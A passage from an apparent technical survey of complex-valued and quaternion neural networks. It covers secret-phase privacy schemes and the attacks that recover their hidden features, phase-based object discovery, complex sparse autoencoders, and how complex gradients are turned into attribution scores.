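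An attacker whose angle is wrong by δ recovers a·cos δ − b·sin δ, where a is the true image and b is the decoy. At 45°, the two contribute equally. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues saw misleading attributes mixed with true ones in the reconstructed images. Five people shown reconstructions of celebrity faces failed to identify 96 per cent of those from the complex network and 24 per cent of those from the real-valued one.

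In the tests closest to probing, an attacker tried to infer hidden attributes. On CelebA (celebrity photographs), the network learned 30 attributes and the attacker tried to infer ten others. On CIFAR-100 (small images), the network learned 20 broad categories and the attacker tried to infer 100 narrower ones. One attack estimated the angle, rotated the features back, and copied the answer from the training image with the most similar features. On CelebA, its error rate was 0.20 with the real-valued network and 0.32 with the complex one. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rose from 0.73 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for blind guessing.

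We can't attribute these increases to phase alone. The real-valued network had the same extra layers but no decoy, rotation or adversarial training, so the comparison changed three things at once. The complex network was also worse at its own task, which suggests some useful information was lost and not just hidden. A better experiment would remove the decoy, the rotation and the adversarial training one at a time.

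### Quaternion and five-part versions

*Deep Quaternion Features for Privacy Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to three-dimensional rotations. It puts the true features and two decoys in the three imaginary parts of a quaternion, ai + bj + ck, and rotates the quaternion with a secret two-sided product. The order of multiplication matters for this rotation but not for the server's layers, because their weights are real numbers. *Rotation-Equivariant Neural Networks for Privacy Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) represents each activation as a list of d numbers instead of a quaternion and rotates it with a d by d matrix, which allows versions with five parts, four of them decoys.

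The table gives error rates in per cent. The attacker estimates the secret rotation and undoes it, then either trains a classifier on the recovered features or copies the answer from the nearest training image. A higher error rate for the attacker means better protection.

| Dataset and network | Error on the network's own task | Attacker's trained classifier | Attacker's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
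| CIFAR-100, real | 18.7 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, complex | 26.8 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100, quaternion | 21.6 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100, five-part | 22.3 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| CelebA, real | 8.0 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| CelebA, complex | 14.8 | 22.2 | 31.7 |
| CelebA, quaternion | 8.2 | 22.2 | 32.8 |
| CelebA, five-part | 8.0 | 25.7 | 32.6 |

The quaternion and five-part networks lost less accuracy on their own tasks than the complex network did, and on CIFAR-100 they were clearly harder to attack. But each extra part also adds a decoy, so these results don't isolate the effect of the rotation either.

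The attack also gets weaker as the number of parts grows. It tried 1,000 random rotations and kept the one that looked best. Reconstructions started to show the same object when the guess was within roughly 5° of the right direction. With quaternions, a random guess has about a 1 in 526 chance of being that close, so 1,000 guesses usually include a good one. With five parts, the chance is about 1 in 92,000, so only about one search in a hundred would include a good guess. The average angle error was 76° to 85° for quaternions. For five parts it was 88° to 91°, which is no better than chance. A more efficient search might have done much better.

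Published attacks on these exact designs are hard to find, but attacks on intermediate features have improved. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) introduces a method that reconstructs recognisable pictures from the features of several ordinary image networks, using only a few pairs of images and features. It concludes that earlier attacks underestimated how much such features reveal. The failure of the 2019 and 2020 attacks is therefore weak evidence that the secret-phase networks would withstand a modern attack.

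In the language-model setup of *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), the user's computer multiplies each token's whole activation vector by a secret orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) before sending it to a server whose weights have been adjusted to match. The secret matrix reduced how often attackers had the right token among their top ten guesses from more than 35 per cent of the time to at most 1.3 per cent.

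But that matrix stays the same from one input to the next, so someone with labelled examples from the same user could train a linear probe on the rotated vectors and reach the same accuracy as on the originals. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that known inputs could allow stronger attacks. The server can also still see the vectors' lengths, the distances between them and the attention scores.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) gives the algebra for a related scheme, in which a secret matrix A mixes the rows of H, a table of hidden states with one row per token. If A is orthogonal, then

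(AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. An observer can therefore calculate the covariance of the hidden states, which records how their coordinates vary together, without knowing A. These are again products of two coordinates, the quantities that a quadratic probe reads. One proposed defence is to mix in secret "shield" vectors, which play much the same role as the decoys in the complex-valued design.

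### Phases that mark objects

Relative phases can also be the easiest part of a network to read. In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022) trained a complex-valued network to compress and reconstruct small greyscale images. Their design follows a neuroscience theory that brain cells fire in step when they respond to parts of the same object. A unit's magnitude represents whether a feature is present, and units with similar phases represent features of the same object.

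Every pixel starts with phase zero. The layers have real-valued weights but can also learn to shift phases, and units with opposite phases suppress each other. The training loss compares only the output's magnitudes with the image, so the network gets no labels for which pixels belong together. Different shapes still end up with different phases, often almost as far apart as possible.

A linear probe would be a poor way to read these phases because a phase of 90° can mark different objects in different images. Löwe and colleagues proved that their network is equivariant, so its output phases depend on the arbitrary phase given to the input pixels. The useful information is which phases within an image are close together. They therefore placed each phase on a circle and grouped the points with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They used one cluster for each object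 and one for the background.

Clustering is closely related to a quadratic probe. The squared distance between two points on the unit circle is

|u − v|² = 2 − 2·Re(u·conj(v))

so k-means groups units by the same conjugate products, but it has no labels to learn from. This makes it less likely than a trained probe to learn the task itself. It does need to know the number of objects, and it needs some care with phases near zero magnitude, which are mostly noise. Löwe and colleagues shrank those points towards the centre of the circle.

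The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match, measured how closely the clusters matched the true outlines. With the background excluded, the complex autoencoder scored 1.00 on images with two or three simple shapes, 0.97 on images with a handwritten digit and a shape, and 0.67 on images with four shapes. The decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs the image, was also trained to rebuild one object at a time from a single cluster of internal features. It did so accurately, which shows that each cluster contains the information needed to rebuild its object.

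This success didn't extend to colour images. *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) found that the original network scored close to zero on three standard image sets. The paper changed the network's output layers and added a training loss that pushes apart the phases of image patches whose magnitudes differ. *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynCx, which has complex weights and modReLU. SynCx starts with random phases and passes the image through the network several times, feeding the output phases back in. The table compares these networks with Rotating Features, a related design from 2023, and with SlotAttention, a real-valued network that keeps a separate vector for each object.

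| Network | Tetrominoes (coloured blocks) | dSprites (flat shapes) | CLEVR (rendered 3D objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complex autoencoder | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Version from Stanić and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Rotating Features | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| SynCx, from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| SlotAttention | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A high score doesn't guarantee that phase represents objects rather than features such as colour. On a greyscale version of CLEVR, the score for Rotating Features fell from 0.65 to 0.22, so its clusters had depended heavily on colour. The score for SynCx fell less, from 0.59 to 0.45.

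One of the failures may be the most useful result for interpretability. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained a version of SynCx that has the same number of parameters but doesn't shrink the image inside the network. It reconstructed Tetrominoes images with about a thirtieth of the error, but its phase clusters scored only 0.10, compared with 0.89 for the normal version. Without the need to compress, training put little pressure on the network to organise its phases by object. Two complex-valued networks with almost the same design can therefore both do a task well even though only one has phases that a person can interpret.

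SynCx also shows that the choice of layer matters. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues clustered the activations one layer before the output because the output phases separated the objects less clearly. They first set all magnitudes outside the background to one, so that only phase could affect the clusters.

### Phases in weights and word embeddings

Some evidence that phase matters comes from weights instead of activations. Nie and Yuan (2021), in *Neural network is heterogeneous*, trained small complex networks to recognise handwritten digits. After each training step, they tested versions of the network that kept only the phases or only the magnitudes of its weights. The phase-only version, with every magnitude set to one, worked about as well as a network with half of its weights deleted at random. The magnitude-only version's accuracy was no better than the 10 per cent expected by chance.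 The same pattern held in wider, narrower and deeper networks.

Removing the phases of the weights damages the networks much more than setting all the magnitudes to one, but this may mostly reflect the importance of cancellation in any network. Without their phases, the weights are all positive real numbers. The networks used complex ReLU, whose outputs have no negative real or imaginary parts, so hidden units could no longer cancel each other in the next layer. Nie and Yuan found the same pattern in real-valued networks, where keeping the signs of the weights worked far better than keeping their sizes. The result therefore doesn't show that phase carries more of the meaning in activations, which are what a probe reads.

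There is also a small study of phase in the activations of a language model. Vishwakarma and Agostino examined the learned word vectors of Phase-Associative Memory, using pairs of synonyms, antonyms and random words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each pair they computed a normalised conjugate product:

c = Σ conj(z₁ⱼ)·z₂ⱼ / (‖z₁‖·‖z₂‖)

Here z₁ⱼ and z₂ⱼ are the j-th components of the two words' vectors. The phase of c is a kind of average phase difference between the words, and its magnitude measures how closely they match. Rotating one component of every word vector by the same angle doesn't change c, so phase freedom doesn't affect this measurement. Although the model was trained without synonym labels, synonyms clustered near a phase difference of zero and matched more closely than usual. Random pairs had phase differences all around the circle.

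But ordinary similarity could produce the same pattern. The real part of c is the cosine similarity of the two word vectors in the real rewriting, which is the standard measure of how alike they are. Suppose synonyms have a real part of about 0.5, with random noise of about 0.1 in both the real and imaginary parts. Their phase differences will then mostly be within about 11° of zero, even if the imaginary part is only noise. For unrelated words, both parts are noise, so the phase can be anything.

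The model's output layer also uses only the real part of such products to score the next word, so training directly pushes that part to be meaningful. A good control would be the real-valued model that Vishwakarma and Agostino trained for comparison. If we paired the coordinates of its word vectors and its synonyms also clustered near zero, the pattern would show only that synonyms have similar vectors.

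## Sparse autoencoders on complex and quaternion activations

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so its results depend more on the assumptions about features built into its design. A standard SAE models each feature as a non-negative multiple of one fixed direction, so all the contributions of one latent (a dictionary entry and its strength) lie on a single ray from the origin.

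A complex feature whose phase can take any value doesn't fit this assumption. It contributes r·e^(iθ)·d, where d is a complex vector. As r and θ vary, these contributions fill a plane in the real rewriting, just as a single complex unit's do, so the SAE has to cover that plane with rays.

### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose the magnitude is always 1, so that the feature's points form a circle. An SAE has N latents pointing in evenly spaced directions, and only one can be active at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction misses by a distance of sin φ. The worst case is halfway between two directions, where φ = π/N, so the largest squared error is

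sin²(π/N)

If a real-valued sparse autoencoder reconstructs each point on a circle with one of n evenly spaced latents, the worst-case squared error is sin²(π/n) of the point's squared norm. This error is 0.146 for 8 latents and 0.017 for 24, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes 315. A complex dictionary needs only one entry, d, because multiplying d by e^(iθ) gives every point on the circle exactly.

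If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct the whole plane. But many SAEs penalise the total strength of their latents, which favours extra directions. With four latents pointing right, up, left and down, reconstructing a point at 45° and distance 1 from the origin takes a strength of 0.71 from each of two latents, or 1.41 in total. A fifth latent pointing at 45° could reconstruct it with a strength of 1.

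*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the sparsity penalty isn't too large, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss, even when the existing directions already span that subspace. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents.

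Another of their results applies when the SAE can use only k latents for a feature with d dimensions, and k is smaller than d. The number of directions needed for an error of at most ε then grows at least as fast as

(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where t is the feature's length. With one latent active at a time, halving the error doubles this bound for a complex feature, which has two real dimensions, and multiplies it by eight for a quaternion feature, which has four. The problem disappears once the SAE can use as many latents as the feature has dimensions. Current SAEs usually have dozens of latents active at once, so nothing forces them to split a complex feature into many pieces, although a penalty on total strength may still encourage it.

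### Circles in real-valued networks

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The latents tiled the circle, each responding to one arc. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens.

They worried that common features of this kind could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a curved feature represented by n latents is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, a growing share of the latents goes to tiling common curved features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

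The formula for the circle suggests that complex features would not cause this problem on their own. The squared error falls roughly as 1/N², so β is about 2, well above the α of 0.5 used in the simulation. Quaternion features may be riskier. If one latent at a time has to cover all the directions in four dimensions, the squared error falls only as N^(−2/3). Michaud and colleagues don't know the true value of α for real networks, or whether real SAEs are in the harmful range.

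They also found that tiling stopped early when the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2. This matters for complex features, whose magnitudes would normally vary with how strongly the feature is present. Tiling probably stopped early because the arc a ReLU latent responds to changes with distance. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 responds within 26° of its direction at distance 1, within 63° at distance 2, and not at all at distances below 0.9. An SAE that picks the strongest latents can divide the plane by angle at any distance, so it may still tile.

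Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents concepts such as days, colours and temperatures as curves or surfaces, and moving an activation along one changes the model's output smoothly. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on the activations. The SAEs needed many more latents than each concept had dimensions, and the latents' ranges overlapped, whereas ideally a small fixed group of latents would span each concept. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade.

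Bhalla and colleagues then tried to group the latents after training. Cosine similarity failed because latents for the same concept didn't reliably point in similar directions. They had more success using statistics on which latents are active together, though they call this a workaround.

A complex network offers another way to group latents, which nobody seems to have tried. We can convert two dictionary directions d and e back to complex vectors of length one and compute

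|Σ conj(dⱼ)·eⱼ|

This measure equals 1 if e is a rotated copy of d, whatever the angle. Ordinary cosine similarity falls to zero at a quarter turn, so two latents on the same circle would look unrelated.

### Dictionaries of small subspaces

Researchers can build the groups into the dictionary instead of regrouping latents after training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, whose entries are blocks of several directions. Each active block contributes a point in its subspace. The norm of the block's coefficients measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the subspace shows which version of the concept it is. These roles are close to those of magnitude and phase.

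The autoencoder has three versions. The Vanilla version keeps the k longest blocks. The Grassmannian version does the same, but makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. The Group Lasso version shortens every block by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero. All three select blocks by length alone, so the axes inside a block can rotate freely, much as phase freedom lets a complex unit's axes rotate.

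To compare methods, Fel and colleagues made artificial activations by adding points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They measured how much of each shape's variation the best-matching entry could reproduce. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test with 128 features, half of them straight lines. A score of 1 is perfect, but scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable because the data differed.

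| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| SAE with latents grouped after training | – | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | – |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 |

The mixture of factor analysers comes from *From Directions to Regions* (2026). The method divides activation space into regions and describes the variation within each one. The test puts it at a disadvantage because it assumes each activation belongs to one region, whereas the artificial activations are sums of several features. When Fel and colleagues changed the method to add up its subspaces, its score rose to 0.88. Block-sparse featurizers already assume a sum, so their high scores show that they work when that assumption is true.

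Nobody knows the true features of networks like DINOv3, an image model from Meta, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe DINOv3's activations to a given accuracy. Blocks needed fewer bits than an SAE, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used about three on average. Many features in this real-valued network therefore have about as many dimensions as a complex number (two) or a quaternion (four), though they don't necessarily follow either kind of arithmetic.

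A second image network, InceptionV1, shows that a circular feature can take up more than one plane. Earlier researchers had found many neurons in it that each detect curves at a particular angle. A single block covered all the angles. As a curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution went round once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes held 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. If a complex network represented curves this way, one complex dictionary entry could capture only the rotation in the first plane. The dictionary would need three entries that were active together, with phases that changed by θ, 2θ and 3θ as the curve turned by θ.

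Dalili and Mahdavi tested a similar design on language models. Their subspace-aware SAE has groups of up to six directions and a penalty that lets a group use fewer. In GPT-2, they tested whether the units that best detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also show which member of the family is present. One group predicted the member with 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. In Mistral-7B, one group contained the twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Removing that group's subspace from an activation lowered the model's probability of naming a month next from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent.

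The groups also had drawbacks. Replacing GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions preserved 98.7 per cent of its predictive performance, compared with 99.6 or 99.7 per cent for ordinary SAEs. Written explanations were worse at predicting when a group would be active, scoring 83.2 per cent against 86.3 to 88.4, perhaps because one description has to cover several related meanings. Descriptions of a complex entry could have the same problem if they cover its magnitude and ignore its phase.

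Blocks don't fully prevent splitting either. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some features were divided between two blocks, usually with nearly perpendicular subspaces. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent. Blocks could also merge unrelated features, and some blocks each held three straight-line features. A dictionary that mixes blocks of one, two and three dimensions should avoid this, but all four of their attempts to train one failed. A dictionary that mixes real and complex entries could be just as hard to train.

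The evidence from steering is mixed. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) used features to make a robot model reach for a different object. For changes to the instruction's noun, about two blocks reproduced 83.8 per cent of the effect of swapping the full activation, and 3.5 SAE latents reproduced 81.9 per cent. For changes to the image, about 20 blocks reproduced 84.6 per cent and 36 latents reproduced 97.3 per cent. Each block had three coordinates, so steering with blocks meant adjusting more numbers than steering with latents.

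### Using a known symmetry

If we know how inputs can be transformed, we can build the transformation into the SAE. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) does this for images that look equally natural when rotated or flipped, such as photographs of galaxies. An ordinary SAE may need a separate latent for the same object at every angle. The equivariant SAE is meant to give the same feature strengths for every rotation of an image. A separate learned matrix M describes how a quarter turn of the image changes the activations, and applying M twice gives the change for a half turn.

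On artificial images of shapes, the learned matrices explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in the transformed activations. They explained 94 to 95 per cent for galaxies, where assuming no change explained 91 to 92 per cent, and 88 to 89 per cent for blood cells, where assuming no change explained 78 to 81 per cent. Probes trained on the equivariant SAEs' outputs were more accurate than probes trained on the other SAEs' outputs. The equivariant SAEs often had worse reconstructions, so choosing a design by reconstruction error alone would often have favoured the SAEs with less accurate probes.

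A phase-equivariant complex network doesn't need a learned matrix, because rotating the phase of its input by θ multiplies every activation by e^(iθ). But this rule only covers rotating the whole input by the same phase. In the networks that Löwe and colleagues trained to separate objects by phase, different objects in the same image have different phases, so an SAE for these networks needs a separate phase for each active feature.

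### A complex sparse autoencoder

There seems to be no published SAE trained on a complex-valued language model, and probably none trained on a quaternion one. Complex autoencoders exist, including Löwe and colleagues' network, but that network learns from images rather than from another network's activations, and it has no large dictionary with only a few active entries.

A complex SAE is easy to write down. For a complex activation x, it computes

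u = W_enc·x

fⱼ = max(|uⱼ| − tⱼ, 0)·uⱼ/|uⱼ|

x̂ = W_dec·f

The encoder and decoder weights are complex, and each threshold tⱼ is real. If uⱼ is zero, so is fⱼ. Training would minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the magnitudes |fⱼ|. Another option is to keep only the k entries with the largest magnitudes.

The second equation is modReLU with an offset of −tⱼ, so the threshold applies to the magnitude and the phase passes through unchanged. It is also the Group Lasso featurizer's rule for blocks of two, because a complex number's magnitude is the length of the vector formed by its real and imaginary parts. Complex ReLU would be a poor replacement because it produces only numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both non-negative, so each entry could cover only a quarter of its plane.

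Under this penalty, tiling a circle with several entries has no advantage. If every entry has length one, the sum of the magnitudes is at least the length of the reconstructed vector. A single complex entry reaches this minimum at every phase, so extra copies at other angles can't reduce the penalty. A feature that needs several complex dimensions, like the curve feature with its three planes, could still split.

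A complex SAE can also handle the random-angle example on which linear probes failed. The activations were e^(iθ)·(1, 1) for cats and e^(iθ)·(1, −1) for dogs, with a new random θ for each input. With one dictionary entry along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), every input has a single active entry. The phase of that entry captures the random angle, and a probe can tell cats from dogs by the magnitudes. The penalty is lower for this dictionary than for one with an entry for each unit, because with entries of length one, the total strength for each input is √2 instead of 2.

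The phase of each dictionary entry is arbitrary, so only the change in a coefficient's phase between inputs is meaningful. The equations have no added offsets, so rotating all of x by one angle rotates f and x̂ by the same angle. Subtracting the average activation first, as many SAEs do, would break this property unless the average is zero.

### Testing whether the planes are complex

Written in real coordinates, a complex SAE is a block-sparse featurizer with two directions per block. The one extra restriction is that these directions must be d and i·d, so the plane they span is closed under multiplication by i.

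This restriction halves the size of the decoder. For a layer with n complex units, a complex entry contains 2n real numbers, while a free block of two contains 4n. With 1,000 units and 16,000 entries, the decoder has 32 million real numbers instead of 64 million.

The free version also has a complex form. If f is the coefficient, the contribution of a free block is

f·d + conj(f)·e

where d and e are two separate complex vectors. *Widely Linear Complex-valued Autoencoder* (2019) added conjugate terms of this kind to an ordinary autoencoder to make it more flexible. An SAE with free blocks can represent anything that a complex SAE of the same size can, so at their best settings its reconstructions should be at least as good. The useful comparison is whether the extra parameters help.

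We can also measure the restriction directly, by training free blocks of two on a complex network and checking how close their planes are to being closed. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one that span a block's plane, written as complex vectors. The vector i·u also has length one and is always perpendicular to u in the real rewriting. The only part of it that can lie in the plane is therefore the part along v, which has size

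κ = |Im(Σ conj(uⱼ)·vⱼ)|

The plane is closed if κ = 1, and multiplying by i moves u completely out of it if κ = 0. The value doesn't depend on which pair of perpendicular directions we choose. For a random plane in a layer of 1,000 complex units, κ is typically about 0.02, so values near 1 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Blocks of three, which Fel and colleagues often used, can't be closed, because a closed subspace has an even number of real dimensions.

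Even an untrained network might produce a high κ, because a complex unit always contributes to the next layer within a closed plane, whatever its phase represents. A high κ would therefore not prove that the network uses phase. Measuring κ on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of it comes from the architecture alone.

How the points are distributed within the plane also matters. Suppose a unit's real part represents cats and its imaginary part cars, and the two rarely occur together. The plane is perfectly closed, but the points form a cross instead of a ring. A complex SAE would merge the two features into one entry, while an ordinary SAE would probably separate them. This is most likely in networks with split activations, where the real and imaginary axes have fixed meanings. We could then rotate a coefficient by 90°, keeping its magnitude fixed, and check whether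 the output changes to another member of the same family.

### Complex dictionaries for images and sounds

Dictionaries with complex coefficients predate SAEs for language models. Cadieu and Olshausen (2008), in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, trained one on films of animals in grassland. They represented each 20 by 20 pixel patch as a sum of terms Re(conj(zᵢ)·Aᵢ), where the Aᵢ are 400 complex patterns. A penalty kept most of the magnitudes of the coefficients zᵢ small and discouraged sudden changes in them, but it did not constrain the phases.

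Most of the learned patterns were small edges at particular angles. The magnitude of a coefficient controlled whether the edge was present, and the phase controlled its position. When an edge moved, its phase changed steadily. A second layer learned which phases tend to change together, and its units responded to types of motion, such as a shift or a stretch, largely regardless of what was moving. The model learned all of this without labels for edges or motion, which is encouraging for a complex SAE.

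But the pixels were real numbers, so multiplication by i was not defined on the images, and no plane could be closed under it. The real and imaginary parts of each pattern were free to differ, and training moved them roughly a quarter of a wave apart. In the terms used above, the dictionary was made of free blocks of two, written with complex numbers.

Methods of this kind worked less well on natural sounds. *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds* (Młynarski, 2013) reports that one rarely gave features whose magnitude stayed the same as the phase changed. Młynarski's model therefore also assumes that magnitude and phase both change smoothly over time. A dictionary with complex coefficients will always produce phases, but whether they mean anything depends on the data and on the model's other assumptions, and the same could easily be true of activations.

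### Which side the quaternion goes on

A quaternion SAE works the same way, with a quaternion coefficient q for each dictionary entry d and a threshold on the coefficient's length. But the order of multiplication matters, because d·q and q·d are generally different.

The network's own weights determine the order. Suppose a layer multiplies its input from the left by a matrix of quaternions, W. If we write a feature's contribution with the coefficient on the right, then

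W(d·q) = (W·d)·q

With the coefficient q on the right, the layer changes the feature's direction from d to W·d and leaves q unchanged, so we can follow the feature through the layer. This doesn't work with the coefficient on the left. For a single unit with W = i, d = 1 and q = j, the layer outputs W(q·d) = ij = k, but moving the coefficient to the front gives q(W·d) = ji = −k. If the network multiplies by its weights from the right, as in Yamauchi and colleagues' speech models, the coefficients belong on the left.

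A similar choice arises in restoring damaged video. *Quaternion Tensor Completion with Sparseness for Color Video Recovery* (2022) transforms colour video into a form in which most values are close to zero, and has to define separate left-handed and right-handed versions of the transformation.

The encoder needs the right order too. If d has length one and x = d·q, we can recover the coefficient with

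Σ conj(dⱼ)·xⱼ = q

For example, if d = (1, i)/√2 and q = j, the activation is (j, k)/√2, and the formula correctly gives (j − ik)/2 = j = q. With the factors in the opposite order, it gives (j − ki)/2 = 0, so an encoder that multiplied on the wrong side would miss this feature.

Each entry again has an arbitrary starting point, because we can replace d with d·p and q with conj(p)·q, for any quaternion p of length one, without changing the contribution. To compare the coefficients from two inputs, we should therefore compute conj(q₁)·q₂, in which p cancels, rather than q₂·conj(q₁), which still depends on p.

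Written in real numbers, a quaternion dictionary entry is a block of the four directions d, d·i, d·j and d·k. It has a quarter as many decoder parameters as a free block, whose four directions are learned independently. For a network that multiplies by its weights from the left, the test for closed planes becomes a test of whether free blocks stay within the same subspace when multiplied by i, j and k from the right. Blocks that involve only one unit pass whether we multiply from the left or the right, because they contain every possible quaternion value of that unit, so only blocks spread over several units are informative.

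The coefficient q can go on either side when the weights are real, but neither side works for some quaternion networks. A two-sided layer computes RxR̄, which puts a factor on each side of q. When such a layer sums several inputs with different rotations, we can't factor q out of the sum on either side. Free blocks are safer for these networks.

They are also a better starting point for Barmase's quaternion language model, because its real-valued attention layers can mix the four parts of a quaternion in any way. A feature that starts as a quaternion multiple of one direction may no longer be one after the next attention layer.

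## Attribution with complex and quaternion gradients

People usually read attribution scores as a heat map, which needs one real number for each pixel. Several methods convert a complex gradient to a real score, and they can produce very different maps for the same network.

### From a complex gradient to a real score

The Wirtinger derivatives combine the rates at which a real output f changes with the real part x and the imaginary part y of an input z:

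∂f/∂z = ½(∂f/∂x − i·∂f/∂y)

∂f/∂conj(z) = ½(∂f/∂x + i·∂f/∂y)

For example, if f = |z|² = x² + y², the second derivative, ∂f/∂z̄, is ½(2x + 2iy) = z. It points directly away from the origin, which is the direction in which |z|² increases fastest. This derivative points in the direction of fastest increase for any real output. Below, g = a + bi is twice this derivative, so a is the rate of change with x and b is the rate of change with y.

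Eilers and Jiang tested two ways of turning a complex gradient into a score. One takes its magnitude, and the other adds its real and imaginary parts. For a gradient of 1 − i, the magnitude is √2 and the sum is 0. The sum is misleading because the output does respond to the input, rising with its real part and falling with its imaginary part at the same rate. The magnitude avoids this problem, but it is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

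A third option is to multiply the gradient by the input. In the real rewriting, this gives ax + by, which in complex form is

Re(conj(g)·z)

The table shows all three scores for a hidden unit with activation z = 3 − 4i and gradient g = 1 − i, before and after we rotate the unit's incoming weights by 90° and undo the rotation in the next layer. The activation becomes 4 + 3i and the gradient becomes 1 + i, but the network computes the same function.

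| Score | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the gradient | √2 | √2 |
| Real part plus imaginary part | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 7 | 7 |

Rotating the activation by any angle leaves gradient times input unchanged, because the gradient rotates with it, just as a retrained probe's weights do. One of the two factors must be conjugated, because otherwise the rotations add instead of cancelling and the score again depends on an arbitrary angle.

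Gradient times input keeps only the real part of conj(g)·z, though, so it misses the effect of changing the phase. In the example, conj(g)·z = 7 − i. The real part, 7, gives the effect of scaling the magnitude, so making z one per cent longer raises the output by about 0.07. The imaginary part, with its sign reversed, gives the effect of changing the phase, so increasing the phase by 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) raises the output by about 0.01. If an output depended only on phase, every input would score zero. Drawing separate maps for magnitude and phase would be safer.

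### Integrated gradients along a straight line or a circle

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extended integrated gradients to complex numbers. If c is the baseline value of a coordinate z, its score is

2∫ Re(∂f/∂z·(z − c)) dt

where t runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line from the baseline to the input. They derived the formula by treating the real and imaginary parts as two real inputs and adding their scores. Running ordinary integrated gradients on the real rewriting and adding each pair therefore gives the same result. The scores for all coordinates add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

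Kechris and colleagues used this method to explain real-valued networks in terms of frequencies. In one demonstration, they built a small network by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. A heat map over time highlighted regularly spaced moments, which revealed little about how the network worked. A heat map over frequency highlighted the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other, which matched the two filters they had built into the network.

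The baseline matters more when phase carries information. On a straight line from zero to z, the magnitude grows but the phase stays fixed, so the score measures the effect of adding z with that phase. To measure the effect of the phase, we could choose a baseline with the same magnitude and a different phase. A straight line between the two would pass through smaller magnitudes, and through zero if the phases were opposite. The derivation by Kechris and colleagues also allows curved paths, so we could instead follow the circle of constant magnitude. Nobody seems to have tested such a path on a complex-valued network.

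### DeepCSHAP

Shapley values are easy to define for complex inputs, because they only require comparing the network's outputs with and without each input. The difficulty is computing them quickly. DeepSHAP does this one layer at a time. For each input to a layer, it calculates a multiplier,

m = φ/(x − E(x))

where φ is the input's contribution and E(x) is its average value, which serves as the baseline. It then combines the multipliers of successive layers in the way that the chain rule combines derivatives.

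This multiplier fails for complex inputs for the same reason as the ordinary complex derivative. If a layer returns the real part of its input and the baseline is zero, the multiplier is 1 for any small real input and 0 for any small imaginary one.

Eilers and Jiang's method, DeepCSHAP, splits each contribution in two. It first adds the real part of the input while the imaginary part stays at its baseline, and records the change in the layer's output. It then adds the imaginary part and records the further change. Dividing each change by the corresponding real difference gives two multipliers, m_R and m_I, which DeepCSHAP combines as the Wirtinger derivatives do:

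P = ½(m_R − i·m_I)

Q = ½(m_R + i·m_I)

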